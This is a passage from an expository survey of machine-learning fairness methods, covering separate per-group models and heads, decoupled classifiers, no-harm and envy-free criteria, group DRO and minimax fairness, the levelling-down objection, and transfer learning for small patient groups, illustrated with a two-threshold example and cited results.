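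Daumé's example is a program that labels words by part of speech. The word "the" is a determiner everywhere, so a weight on its shared copy is enough. "Monitor" is more often a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* and more often a noun in reviews of computer hardware, so its weights belong on the separate copies.

The same approach solves the two-threshold example. Suppose that a model predicts a positive label when a weighted sum is above zero, and that its features are the score and a constant of 1. The shared copies get weights of 1 and −55. A's copy of the constant gets a weight of 5, and B's gets −5. The sums are then

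A: score − 55 + 5 = score − 50  B: score − 55 − 5 = score − 60

*Parameter augmentation* is another way to describe this. As *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) explains, each group's weight is the sum of a shared part g and a part of its own, so that w(A) = g + a and w(B) = g + b. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, here g² + a² + b². For any given w(A) and w(B), this penalty is smallest when g is a third of their sum, and it then equals

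⅓ × [w(A)² + w(B)² + (w(A) − w(B))²]

The last term pulls the groups' weights together, and separate models have no such term. It affects a small group most, because the group's few examples add little to the loss compared with the penalty.

Daumé's domains were kinds of text, not groups of people. One task was to label words in biomedical abstracts, with newspaper text as the source domain. The error rate was 12.0% after training on newspapers alone, 4.2% on abstracts alone, 5.4% on the two pooled and 3.6% with the extra copies. But the method did badly on eight sections of the Brown corpus, a collection of American writing. On one section, its error rate was 4.9%, compared with 3.1% for the pooled model.

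In all eight sections, a model trained only on other domains did better than one trained only on the target. Daumé suspects that these domains were too similar for separate copies to help. A similar quick check for demographic groups A and B is to train a model on each and test both on B. If A's model does better, separate parameters for B are probably a bad idea, either because the groups are similar or because B has too little data. Orouji, Liu and Korem (2024), in *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets*, also urge caution with this method when biological datasets are small.

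### One output layer per group

A neural network can share its encoder between groups and have a separate output layer, or head, for each. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami et al., 2019) calls this domain-independent training. Each training example updates the shared encoder and its own group's head, but no other head.

They first tested it on 50,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object. For five kinds, 95% of the training pictures were in colour, and for the other five, 95% were in greyscale. The test set had every picture in both forms, so a network that used colour as a clue would make many mistakes. They then tested the method on photographs of celebrities, with men and women as the groups and 34 attributes, such as smiling, as the labels. For this test they used mean average precision, which summarizes how well a model ranks people who have an attribute above people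 who don't. They weighted it so that men and women counted equally among the people with each attribute.

| Method | Accuracy on objects | Precision on faces |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 74.7% |
| Oversampling rare combinations | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% and 84.1% (two versions) | 71.9% |
| Separate heads, using the known group's head | 88.9% | 73.8% |
| Separate heads, adding up their scores | 92.0% | 76.3% |

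Adversarial training did worse than ordinary training on both tasks. On the object task, it lowered a new classifier's accuracy at recognizing colour from the features, from 99.0% to 78.2%. It therefore hid the domain only partly and still lost information about the objects.

Separate heads did better than adversarial training on both tasks, but they clearly beat ordinary training only when Wang and colleagues combined the heads. Adding the heads' scores worked best. The head for colour pictures had seen just 250 examples of each object usually shown in grey, and adding the scores let the other head make up for this. The sum applies a single rule to everyone and doesn't require the group at prediction time.

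This worked because the right answer didn't depend on the domain. A cat should be labelled a cat whether the image is in colour or grey. The separate heads kept the network from learning a misleading link between colour and object. Under concept shift, the right answer does depend on the domain. In the two-threshold example, adding the two heads' scores, (score − 50) and (score − 60), gives a threshold of 55, with 5% error in each group. That is worse overall than the best shared threshold, while using each group's own head would give no errors.

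Separate heads also performed worse than oversampling on the face images. They helped most when an attribute was much more common in one gender, and on validation data they improved results for every attribute with at least 80% of its positive examples from one gender. When the imbalance was smaller, the harm from training each head on fewer examples sometimes outweighed the benefit. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) reports that methods for reducing bias in image recognition are much less effective when training data are scarce.

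### Decoupled classifiers

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, give each group its own classifier. A single model that received the group as an extra input would do just as well in the two-threshold example, because the groups' rules differ only by a constant. But a high value of some feature may mean a positive label in one group and a negative label in the other. A linear model can then use the group to move its threshold but not to reverse the direction of its rule, so it can't be right more than half the time in both groups at once. Dwork and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, sharing a model raises the loss by at least a quarter for linear models and for decision trees of limited size.

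Their method first finds, for each group separately, the most accurate classifier for every possible number of positive predictions. It then tries every combination of one classifier per group and picks the combination with the lowest joint loss. The designer chooses the formula for this loss, for example a weighted sum of the overall error and the difference between the groups' shares of positive predictions. The designer therefore has to state how much accuracy to give up for how much equality.

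In the two-threshold example, a joint loss that counts only errors gives thresholds of 50 and 60, which select 50% of A and 40% of B. Strict demographic parity requires equal thresholds. Because A is nine times as large as B, lowering B's threshold to 50 meets this requirement with the fewest total errors, but it returns B to the 10% error it had under the pooled model. Separate classifiers do not resolve the conflict between accuracy and parity, and when the loss counts everyone equally, the added errors fall on the smaller group.

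Some joint losses also lead to levelling down. Dwork and colleagues examine the loss

(1 − λ) × (error in A + error in B) + λ × |error in A − error in B|

If λ is more than one half, this loss can fall when the better-served group's error rises. The paper compares this to a teacher who closes a gap between students by teaching the stronger ones badly. The guarantee that the method finds the best combination does not cover such losses.

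When a group is small, they borrow data from everyone else at a discount. To train B's classifier, they minimize

(number of errors in B) + θ × (number of errors outside B)

where θ is between 0 and 1. A value of 0 uses B's data alone, and a value of 1 pools everyone. They also derive a formula for θ. It depends on B's size and on Δ, a limit on how differently two groups can be affected by a switch from one classifier to another. The best θ is zero once B has at least (2/Δ²) × ln(2C/δ) members, where C is the number of candidate classifiers and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails.

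The two-threshold example shows that using a formula to decide how much data to borrow can go wrong. Moving the threshold from 50 to 60 adds 10 points of error in A and removes 10 in B, so Δ is 20 points. With 101 whole-number thresholds and a δ of 5%, B would need 416 members before the formula gave A's data no weight. B has only 100, and the formula's best θ is about 0.32. But at any θ above 1/9, A's 900 members together outweigh B's 100. Choosing B's threshold by weighted error alone would therefore return it to 50, although B's own data would have put it within about half a point of 60. The formula is designed for the worst case, and this case is much easier because the labels contain no noise.

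The full method avoids this problem when the input is a single score, because it first fixes the number of positives in B, which also fixes the threshold. With many inputs, the borrowed data can still change the result. Dwork and colleagues use a better safeguard in their experiments, where they choose θ by testing a range of values on held-out data.

Those experiments used 45 public datasets, with an arbitrary yes-or-no feature standing in for the sensitive attribute. Borrowing clearly helped on a number of them. A single model that received the group as an input often did better than decoupled classifiers trained without borrowing. Because the groups were mostly stand-ins, the experiments are better evidence about the effect of sample size than about how real demographic groups differ.

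### When every group prefers its own model

Separate models can leave a group worse off, so a designer needs a rule for when to use them. Zafar, Valera and colleagues borrow one from the economics of fair division in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017). Under their rule, each group should prefer its own treatment or outcomes to the alternatives, even if the groups are not treated equally. *Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) turns this into two conditions on accuracy. Rationality requires each group's model to be at least as accurate for that group as the pooled model, and envy-freeness requires it to be at least as accurate for that group as any other group's model.

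Both conditions concern errors on new people. With yes-or-no labels, when two models disagree about a person, exactly one is right. So if one model has a lower error rate for a group, more members of the group gain from it than lose from it.

Ustun and colleagues construct a case in which two groups have opposite patterns and one group is slightly larger. The pooled model fits the larger group, with an error rate of 33% for that group and 67% for the smaller one. Requiring equal accuracy changes both rates to 50%. With separate models, both groups have an error rate of 33%.

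The thresholds of 50 and 60 also meet both conditions, because B gains from having its own threshold and A loses nothing. Whether B's members would be content depends on what a positive label means for them. They have good reason to want an accurate diagnosis, but if the label decides who gets a loan, those who score between 50 and 60 would prefer A's threshold. Ustun and colleagues therefore recommend their conditions for fields such as medicine, and consider parity appropriate for hiring and sentencing.

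They prove that both conditions hold with high probability once every group has enough people. The number needed quadruples when a group's advantage from its own model halves. For smaller groups, they look for a coarser division. Their algorithm starts with the pooled model and splits the population by one attribute at a time, such as age or sex, each time choosing the split that seems least likely to violate the conditions. It then tests each stage on held-out data and discards any in which a group does significantly worse with its assigned model than with an alternative. From the remaining stages, it picks the one with the lowest error for the worst-served group.

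They compared this with a separate logistic regression for each group. The table shows the results on test data. A violation is a statistically significant breach of either condition.

| Task | Groups | Models chosen | Largest gain in accuracy for a group | Change in accuracy gap | Violations | Violations with a model for every group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 9 | 10.0 points | +1.9 points | 0 | 1 |
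| Sleep apnea | 6 | 2 | 30.8 points | −6.8 points | 0 | 0 |
| Rearrest | 6 | 2 | 2.2 points | −2.6 points | 0 | 3 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 4 | 2.8 points | +0.8 points | 0 | 1 |
| Violent rearrest | 6 | 6 | 14.4 points | −8.4 points | 0 | 0 |

The gap between groups grew in two of the five tasks. This is consistent with the conditions, which allow the best-served group to gain the most.

Finding no violations is weaker evidence when a group is small. The test assumes that a group prefers its assigned model unless the data show otherwise, and a small group may have too little data to do so. Ustun and colleagues call this an optimistic viewpoint and mention the reverse test, which would keep the pooled model unless the data favoured a separate one. For small groups, the reverse test seems safer.

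### Selective demographic experts

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, apply the no-harm idea to images. They argue that separate output layers are not enough if the underlying features suit only the majority. Their network has one encoder, which is rewarded in training when a discriminator can identify the group, the reverse of adversarial training. The method also learns a central point for each combination of group and label, and moves each person's features towards the point for their own combination and away from the others. Each group then has its own linear output layer, which completes what the researchers call a demographic expert.

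The last step is to compare each group's expert with a pooled model on validation data and withhold any expert that does worse for its group. If every expert does worse, everyone gets the pooled model. Tan and colleagues use two versions of this rule. One gives each group the better of its two models. The other selects the combination of models with the smallest gap between groups, with some weight on overall performance, while keeping every group at or above the pooled model's level.

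They tested the method on three medical datasets and two sets of face photographs. The table gives AUC for the worst-served group in the medical tasks. The separate heads in the table take the pooled model's features as input.

| Task and attribute | Pooled model | Adversarial training | Separate heads | Selective experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, gender | 82.8% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.5% |
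| Skin cancer, age | 75.1% | 72.9% | 73.7% | 76.0% |
| Chest X-ray, gender | 81.5% | 79.4% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Chest X-ray, race | 81.7% | 81.3% | 81.9% | 82.2% |
| Glaucoma, gender | 80.5% | 81.8% | 84.2% | 81.2% |
| Glaucoma, race | 78.1% | 78.3% | 80.4% | 78.6% |

The selective experts beat the pooled model in every row, and none of the eight alternatives in the study was as consistent. But the improvements are small. Overall AUC rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points, and in the two comparisons by race it rose by less than the spread between repeated runs. On faces, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.5 points.

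On the glaucoma dataset, plain separate heads did much better than the experts. Tan and colleagues point out that this dataset has equal numbers of Asian, Black and White patients and nearly equal numbers of men and women. This suggests that plain separate heads may be enough when groups are balanced.

The no-harm rule is only as reliable as the validation data. It relies on future patients resembling the validation patients, and the glaucoma dataset had only 300 validation patients. In one run, the rule withheld an expert that would have raised a group's test AUC from 80.0% to 80.4%.

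The rule also measures harm against the pooled model, which permits a mild form of levelling down. For glaucoma and gender, the two versions of the rule always made the same choice for the worse-served gender, whose average AUC was 81.2%. The version that minimizes the gap gave the other gender the pooled model in all three runs. That gender's average AUC was 82.9%, compared with 83.5% under the other version, and the average gap was 1.8 points instead of 2.3. Neither gender did worse than under the pooled model, but one was denied a better available model without any benefit to the other.

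### Learning the partition

The recorded groups may not be the best way to divide people. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, learn the division from the data. A small neural network, the group classifier, assigns each person to one of K groups based on their inputs, and each group has its own logistic regression. The method trains the classifier and regressions together to increase how much more accurate each group's model is for its members than the pooled model and the other groups' models. The classifier tended to put most people in one group, so the researchers added a penalty for unequal group sizes.

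With two learned groups, the method predicted credit risk correctly for 74.2% of people, compared with 70.7% for a pooled logistic regression and 65.9% for separate models for men and women. On census income, the figures were 83.4% for the learned groups, 81.3% for the pooled model and 80.7% for a split by race. On both tasks, the pooled model was more accurate than splitting people by a sensitive attribute but less accurate than using the learned groups.

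Part of the advantage probably comes from flexibility, because a neural network that chooses between two logistic regressions can express rules that a single logistic regression cannot, even if its groups are meaningless. A comparison with a pooled neural network would help show how much of the advantage comes from flexibility and how much from the groups themselves. The training objective also has a weakness. It increases not only when predictions improve but also when a group's model gets worse for people outside that group, which makes envy-freeness easier to satisfy without improving anyone's predictions.

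Rationality and envy-freeness also apply to the learned groups rather than the demographic groups, so a model could satisfy both and still be less accurate than the pooled model for Black women, for instance. Cai and colleagues prove that their method can match a division by the sensitive attribute if the group classifier can recover that attribute from the inputs. In the two-threshold example the classifier can't, because the score carries no information about the group. Everyone with a score of 55 has to go to the same learned group, so the method can at best match the pooled model.

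### Using group membership at prediction time

Most of these methods need to know a person's group to make a prediction, but a speech-recognition system may not know who is speaking, and people may not want to disclose their ethnicity or may not fit the available categories. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions prohibit using different rules for members of protected groups in certain decisions, such as hiring. They also warn that someone could use decoupled classifiers to discriminate on purpose by choosing a joint loss that disadvantages a group.

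One reply is that the information is often available and already in use. Tan and colleagues point out that doctors routinely consider age, sex and ethnicity in diagnosis and treatment. This is a reasonable defence of a model that uses age to interpret a scan, but it doesn't show that every category in a medical record is useful, and it is a weak argument outside medicine.

Ustun and colleagues offer a more general reply based on consent. Suppose people could withhold their group and receive the pooled model's prediction instead. If rationality holds, most of those whose prediction would change are better off stating their group. If envy-freeness holds, most also have no reason to misstate it. This works when people want an accurate prediction. But a loan applicant from group B with a score of 55 wants the loan, and would do better to withhold their group or claim to belong to A.

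A designer can also build a model that doesn't need to know a person's group at prediction time. Wang and colleagues' summed heads use the group only in training, and Cai and colleagues' method doesn't use it at all. But two people with identical inputs then always get the same prediction, even if they belong to different groups. This does no harm under covariate shift if the model is flexible enough, but under concept shift it brings back the errors that separate parameters were supposed to remove, unless the other inputs reveal enough about the group.

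If they do reveal it, the legal objection may still apply in another form. When Cai and colleagues applied their method to rearrest data, one learned group had a much higher proportion of non-white men under 45, and the other had more non-white women aged 25 to 45. The model was not given race or sex, but it still treated people differently by both. This would be allowed under a rule that forbids only the explicit use of a protected attribute, but might not be under one that also covers proxies.

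## What changes when training protects the worst-served group?

When a single model can't use a person's group, ordinary training tends to make the smaller group bear the errors caused by concept shift. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) also trains a single model, but it minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. It needs group labels only during training.

### From the average to the maximum

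Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, start from the idea that the mix of groups may change after training. A clinic with mostly young patients today may have mostly old ones in ten years. Group DRO considers every possible mix and looks for the model that does best under the mix that is worst for it. If q(g) is the share of group g in the mix and L(g) is the model's average loss on that group, the objective is

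min over models of [ max over q of Σ q(g) · L(g) ]

The shares add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the groups' losses. It is largest when the mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. The objective therefore simplifies to

min over models of [ max over g of L(g) ]

The training objective no longer depends on the sizes of the groups. In the two-threshold example, where the true thresholds are 50 for A's 900 members and 60 for B's 100, a shared threshold of 55 minimizes the larger of the two groups' error rates. Compared with the ordinary threshold of 50, it lowers B's error from 10% to 5% but raises A's from 0% to 5% and the overall error from 1% to 5%. The model misclassifies 45 more members of A and 5 fewer members of B.

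### Alternating updates

Training on whichever group is worst at the moment can be unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and changes the weights gradually. Each step works on a small batch of data:

1. Compute the loss L(g) of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight q(g) by exp(η · L(g)), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Change the model's parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers Σ q(g) · L(g).

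The number η controls how fast the weights change. For example, if A and B each start with a weight of 0.5 and have losses of 0 and 0.10, then with η equal to 1, B's weight rises to 0.525.

Fixing the weights in advance, for example by giving a small group as much total weight as a large one, is simpler but may not single out the min-max model. In the two-threshold example, equal weights make every threshold from 50 to 60 equally good, and any other weights lead to 50 or 60. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, the min-max model is always among the best models for some set of fixed weights, but that this can fail for the non-convex losses of neural networks. In a task on whether two sentences contradict each other, the worst group's accuracy was 64.8% with equal weighting, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with group DRO.

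### Why strong regularization mattered

At first, group DRO barely helped on two of the three tasks. One was to classify celebrities' hair as blond or dark from photographs. The groups were combinations of gender and hair colour, and the smallest, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

| Training | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
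|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, both networks fitted the training photographs almost perfectly. Even the highest training loss of any group was close to zero, so group DRO had almost nothing left to improve. The errors appeared only on new photographs. *OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit paper, likewise notes that methods of this kind can't be told apart from ordinary training when the ordinary model is already optimal for the worst group.

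Regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, changes this. With a penalty a thousand times the usual strength, neither network could classify every training photograph correctly, and which ones it got wrong depended on the training objective. Training accuracy on the worst group was 40.4% with ordinary training and 93.4% with group DRO. Because accuracy on small groups tends to drop between training and new data, Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on the photographs from 86.7% to 87.8%.

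These gains came with little loss of accuracy elsewhere because blond hair looks much the same on men and women, so a single rule can serve all four groups. The ordinary network had presumably used gender as a shortcut. Under concept shift, as in the two-threshold example, no such rule exists, and the better-served group has to lose some accuracy.

### Minimax group fairness

Fairness researchers arrived at the same objective and call it minimax group fairness. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) adds the condition that the model must be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other available model is better for one group and at least as good for all the others. The condition is necessary because the objective depends only on the worst-served group's error. If noise keeps group B's error at 5% under every model, a model with 1% error in group A and one with 4% have the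 same maximum error, but the added condition rules out the second.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) sets up training as a game between a learner and a regulator. In every round, the learner finds the best model for the current group weights, and the regulator then raises the weights of groups with high error. The result is a random choice among the models from all rounds. Suppose the weights in the two-threshold example start at 0.9 and 0.1, in proportion to the groups' sizes, and η is 1. The learner then picks a threshold of 50 for the first 22 rounds and afterwards alternates between 60 and 50. In the long run, each group has an expected error of 5%, but someone with a score of 55 has about a 50% chance of getting a positive label.

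A minimax model is never worse for any group than a model that gives all groups the same error. The proof is short: if the common error is e, the minimax model's largest error is at most e, and so every group's error is at most e. The difference can be considerable. On records of rearrests in Florida, with groups by race and sex, Diana and colleagues found a largest group error of about 32.5% with minimax training. Equalizing the errors put every group at 38% to 39%. (Both results are for the data used in training.)

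Minimax training can protect a different group from the one people expect. On the census income task, accuracy is lower for men than for women, so minimax training favours men. With logistic regression, Martinez and colleagues raised accuracy for men from 80.5% to 81.0% and lowered it for women from 92.3% to 91.9%, changes about as large as the spread between runs. Yet Chen and colleagues had found that models for this task miss a larger share of high earners among women managers than among men. To address that error, a designer would have to minimize the highest false negative rate of any group while limiting other errors, because predicting a high income for everyone brings that rate to zero.

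Martinez and colleagues report a far larger gain in predicting deaths in intensive care, where worst-group accuracy rose from 19.0% to 72.6% and average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.2%. But they grouped patients by whether they died, as well as by age and ethnicity. The ordinary model did badly on patients who died, so much of the gain probably came from predicting death more often. The gain is therefore little evidence about differences between ages or ethnic groups.

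### Tests on patient records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested these methods with groups defined only by race and ethnicity, sex, and age band. They compared ordinary pooled training with five versions of group DRO on five prediction tasks from three databases of hospital records. They also tried separate models for each group, equal sampling of the groups, and choosing the training settings that worked best for the worst-served group. None of these methods consistently beat pooled training, either overall or for the worst-served group.

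The study's main example is predicting hospital deaths among 212,140 patients at Stanford. The pooled model had an AUC of 85% for women and 78% for men. Group DRO did not narrow this gap by improving predictions for men. Its one clear gain was for patients aged 75 to 90, whose calibration error, the average difference between predicted and actual risk, fell by 0.37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.57). When the groups were age bands, it made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients. Equal sampling, a much simpler method, roughly halved calibration error for Black patients, from 0.65 percentage points.

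The choice of loss may be part of the problem. Pfohl and colleagues found that a group's loss mostly followed its death rate, which was 4.1% in the oldest band and 0.7% among patients under 30. If a model predicted each band's death rate for everyone in it, its cross-entropy (the usual training loss) would be about 0.17 in the oldest band and 0.04 in the youngest. Group DRO would therefore concentrate on the oldest patients. But the pooled model's AUC was 73% in both bands, so it was no better at ranking young patients by risk than old ones. Subtracting the part of the loss that comes from the death rate limited the harm but did not improve results overall, and using AUC to set the weights did the most harm.

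The authors caution that they used flexible models and large datasets, and that benefits might appear with simpler models, smaller samples or more extreme imbalance. Some groups were also too small for precise estimates. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, a related benchmark, tested group DRO and other methods while varying how common the label was in each gender. None of them produced a fairer model than ordinary training without losing overall performance.

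*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) applies group DRO to chest scans, with groups defined by gender and diagnosis. One group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, has five training examples. On small datasets with a high η, the weights can collapse onto a single hard group. This is especially likely when a group's outcomes are hard to predict, because its loss stays high however much weight it gets. The method therefore adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards equality.

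The other problem is an incomplete list of groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that group DRO may fail to help a group missing from the list, or may even harm it. Suppose the two-threshold example also has an unrecorded group C, whose true threshold is 50. Ordinary training makes no errors on C. Group DRO raises the threshold to 55 to help B, and C's error rises to 5%.

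### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers raise the levelling-down objection against strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters in distributing goods. A strict egalitarian would have to welcome abolishing public housing as a way to end its unequal distribution, even though no tenant would gain.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply the objection to machine learning, using a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers could start by changing the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk", which would find more cancers but also cause more false alarms. Once there were too many false alarms, the designers could still close the remaining gap by changing some white patients' predictions from high to low risk.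 The system would then miss more cancers in white patients without finding any more in Black patients.

An algorithm can take this second step without anyone intending it. Equal opportunity doesn't specify the level at which the groups' true positive rates must match, and a typical method picks the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Accuracy usually falls least when the method changes uncertain predictions in both groups, to positive in one and to negative in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular toolkit, on census data. They concede that such a result doesn't prove the loss was needless, and they criticize the common practice of reporting only the gap between groups, which hides who lost and who gained.

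Results for image classifiers are more damaging. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* tested established fairness methods on the celebrity photographs, and all of them lowered accuracy for both men and women. Only the paper's own method, which adds synthetic photographs to the training data, helped the worse-served gender. With 10,000 real photographs, it raised that group's average accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%, but anyone judging it only by the gap in true positive rates would have rejected it, because that gap grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points.

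One reply to the objection is that most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can condemn a needless loss while still caring about equality. Another is that equality can have benefits, such as less stigma or conflict, that might justify some levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this in principle but argue that developers rarely measure these benefits. In cancer screening, it is hard to think of one that would outweigh a missed tumour. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose setting a minimum, such as a true positive rate that every group must reach, and leaving groups above it alone.

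### When a trade is worth accepting

Moving the shared threshold from 50 to 55 is not levelling down in this sense, because B gains and no other shared threshold gives B an error of 5% with a smaller loss to A. But whether a change counts as levelling down depends on which models are available. If the model may use group membership, separate thresholds of 50 and 60 remove all the errors, so the shared threshold of 55 harms both groups needlessly. Anyone who defends 55 must therefore defend the decision not to use group membership.

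Where that decision stands, the case for the trade is that a threshold of 50 puts all the errors on B's members only because there are fewer of them. At 55, members of both groups face the same risk of error. *FAST-CAD* connects group DRO with the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. The 10-point gap at a threshold of 50 fails that condition because it does not benefit B.

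The case against it is that it adds 45 errors in A to prevent 5 in B. A misdiagnosed member of A is no better off than a misdiagnosed member of B, so protecting the worst-served group is not the same as protecting the worst-off people. Preferring 55 on the numbers alone requires counting an error in B as at least nine times as bad as an error in A. But any fixed weight above nine would justify going to 60, where all the errors are in A. The minimax rule stops at 55 because A becomes the worst-served group beyond that point.

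The trade is easier to defend when the worse-served group gains a lot for a small loss elsewhere. In Sagawa and colleagues' final comparison on hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 88.9% and average accuracy fell by 2 points. Diana and colleagues also offer a compromise that minimizes overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen cap. In the two-threshold example, a cap of 8% gives a threshold of 52, which adds 18 errors in A and removes 2 in B, still nine added for each one removed. On data about crime rates and bank marketing, however, Diana and colleagues found that the first reductions in the largest group error lowered overall accuracy the least, so a moderate cap may achieve much of the benefit with a small part of the accuracy loss.

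## Can data from a larger group improve predictions for a smaller one?

Transfer learning uses a larger group's data to train a better model for a smaller group, whereas group DRO mostly changes which group bears a model's errors. Cui (2025), in *Digital pathways connecting social and biological factors to health outcomes and equity*, describes transfer learning as a possible Pareto improvement, because the smaller group can gain while the larger group keeps the model it already has. The source group doesn't have to be European or a majority. One of Cui's examples is a model that was trained on East Asian patients' eye scans to predict refractive errors, such as short-sightedness, and then adapted to South Asian patients.

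Keeping the old model protects the larger group, so the open question is whether the smaller group really gains.

### Routes from one group to another

The simplest method is direct reuse, which applies the source group's model to the target group unchanged. In the two-threshold example, where the true threshold is 50 for group A and 60 for group B, direct reuse gives B a threshold of 50 and an error rate of 10%.

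Fine-tuning goes further. A network first trains on the source group, which is called pretraining, and then trains on the target group's smaller dataset, usually in smaller steps. Suppose that A's data have put the threshold at 50, and that each step on B's data closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 60. After k steps, the threshold is

60 − 10 × 0.9ᵏ

which is about 55 after 7 steps and 59 after 22. Stopping early keeps more of A's rule. This helps when B's data are noisy and A's rule is nearly right for B, but it does harm when B's data are good enough to show that the rule is wrong.

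Gao and Cui (2020), in *Deep transfer learning for reducing health care disparities*, used fine-tuning and two other methods on cancer data. One of the other two was unsupervised pretraining, in which the network receives inputs with some values corrupted and learns how the inputs vary together by reconstructing the originals. Gao and Cui then kept the layers that compress the inputs, added an output layer and trained the result on the target group's labels. Pretraining doesn't use the source group's labels, so concept shift can't affect it, but the network also can't learn from the source group's outcomes.

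The other method was contrastive semantic alignment, which trains on labelled data from both groups at once. It compares pairs made up of one source patient s and one target patient t. If g is the encoder and ‖g(s) − g(t)‖ is the distance between the two patients' features, the loss is

(1 − γ) · L(class) + γ · [L(align) + L(separate)]

L(align) = (1/n) Σ ½ ‖g(s) − g(t)‖², for pairs with the same label

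L(separate) = (1/n) Σ ½ max(0, m − ‖g(s) − g(t)‖)², for pairs with different labels

Here L(class) is the usual prediction loss, γ sets the balance between the parts, and n scales the sums. The alignment term pulls patients with the same outcome together across groups. The separation term pushes patients with different outcomes until they are at least a margin m apart. With Gao and Cui's margin of 0.3, a pair with different outcomes that is 0.1 apart adds ½ × 0.2² = 0.02 to the sum, and a pair 0.3 or more apart adds nothing.

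This is a form of label-conditional alignment that suits small target groups. Pairing each of 200 source patients with each of 30 target patients gives 6,000 pairs to learn from, although they contain no more information than the 230 patients do.

### Cancer prognosis in African American patients

Gao and Cui took their data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US collection in which 80.5% of patients are European American and 9.2% are African American by genetic ancestry. Each task was to predict whether a patient would go a certain time, such as three years, without an event such as death or relapse. The inputs were either the activity of 200 genes in the tumour or the levels of 189 proteins.

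Combining 40 cancers and families of cancers with two kinds of input, four outcomes and five time limits gave 1,600 possible tasks. The researchers kept the 447 tasks with at least five patients from each group in each outcome category. They then dropped every task in which the pooled model's AUC was 65% or less (random guessing gives 50%), which left 224. In the median task, 12% of the patients were African American.

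| Model | Tested on | Median AUC | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | European Americans | 71% | 73% |
| Pooled | African Americans | 68% | 67% |
| Separate | European Americans | 70% | 71% |
| Separate | African Americans | 59% | 58% |
| Transfer | African Americans | 70% | 69% |

Separate models did badly for African Americans, and transfer brought their median AUC almost level with European Americans'. Before transfer, the gap between the groups was larger than 5 points in 142 tasks, and transfer narrowed it in 125 of them. Gao and Cui saw the same pattern in two more tasks, one with East Asian American stomach cancer patients and one with myeloma patients from another dataset.

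To find the cause of the gaps, they simulated patients with 200 features, each of which raised or lowered the chance of a positive label. They created four datasets, one for each combination of equal or unequal group sizes and identical or different group distributions.

| Dataset | Patients in each group | Features with the same effect in both groups | Gap above 5 points, pooled | Gap above 5 points, separate |
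|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218 and 43 | 126 of 200 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 218 and 43 | 200 of 200 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 260 and 260 | 126 of 200 | No | No |
| 4 | 260 and 260 | 200 of 200 | No | No |

The pooled model had a gap between the groups only when they differed in both size and distribution, as they do in the two-threshold example. With separate models, a difference in size alone was enough to produce one.

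Chen and colleagues showed that groups that differ in noise can have unequal errors however much data there is. Gao and Cui's simulation has no noise, because the features fully determine the label in both groups, so their inference that equal amounts of data would eliminate the gaps whatever the difference in distributions is too strong. The absence of a gap in dataset 3 also doesn't mean that pooling was harmless, because a simple pooled model can be equally inaccurate for two groups when features have opposite effects in them.

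### How much of the gain is due to transfer?

The figure of 125 out of 142 depends on an unusual baseline. Gao and Cui define the gap before transfer as

G = ½ (pooled + separate AUC, European Americans) − ½ (pooled + separate AUC, African Americans)

With the medians from the table, this is 70.5 − 63.5 = 7 points, whereas the pooled model's gap is 3 points. Transfer shrinks G whenever its AUC for African Americans is above 63.5%, so a transfer model at 64% would count as a success even though the pooled model reached 68%. The 125 successes are tasks in which transfer beat the average of a good alternative and a poor one, so we can't tell from them how often it beat pooling.

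The way Gao and Cui chose the transfer method also inflates the result. They ran all three methods on every task and reported the one with the best AUC. If the methods were equally good and their measured AUCs varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the three would on average be 1.7 points above their mean. Transfer's whole advantage over pooling is 2 points in the median. A fair test would choose the method on one set of patients and measure its AUC on another.

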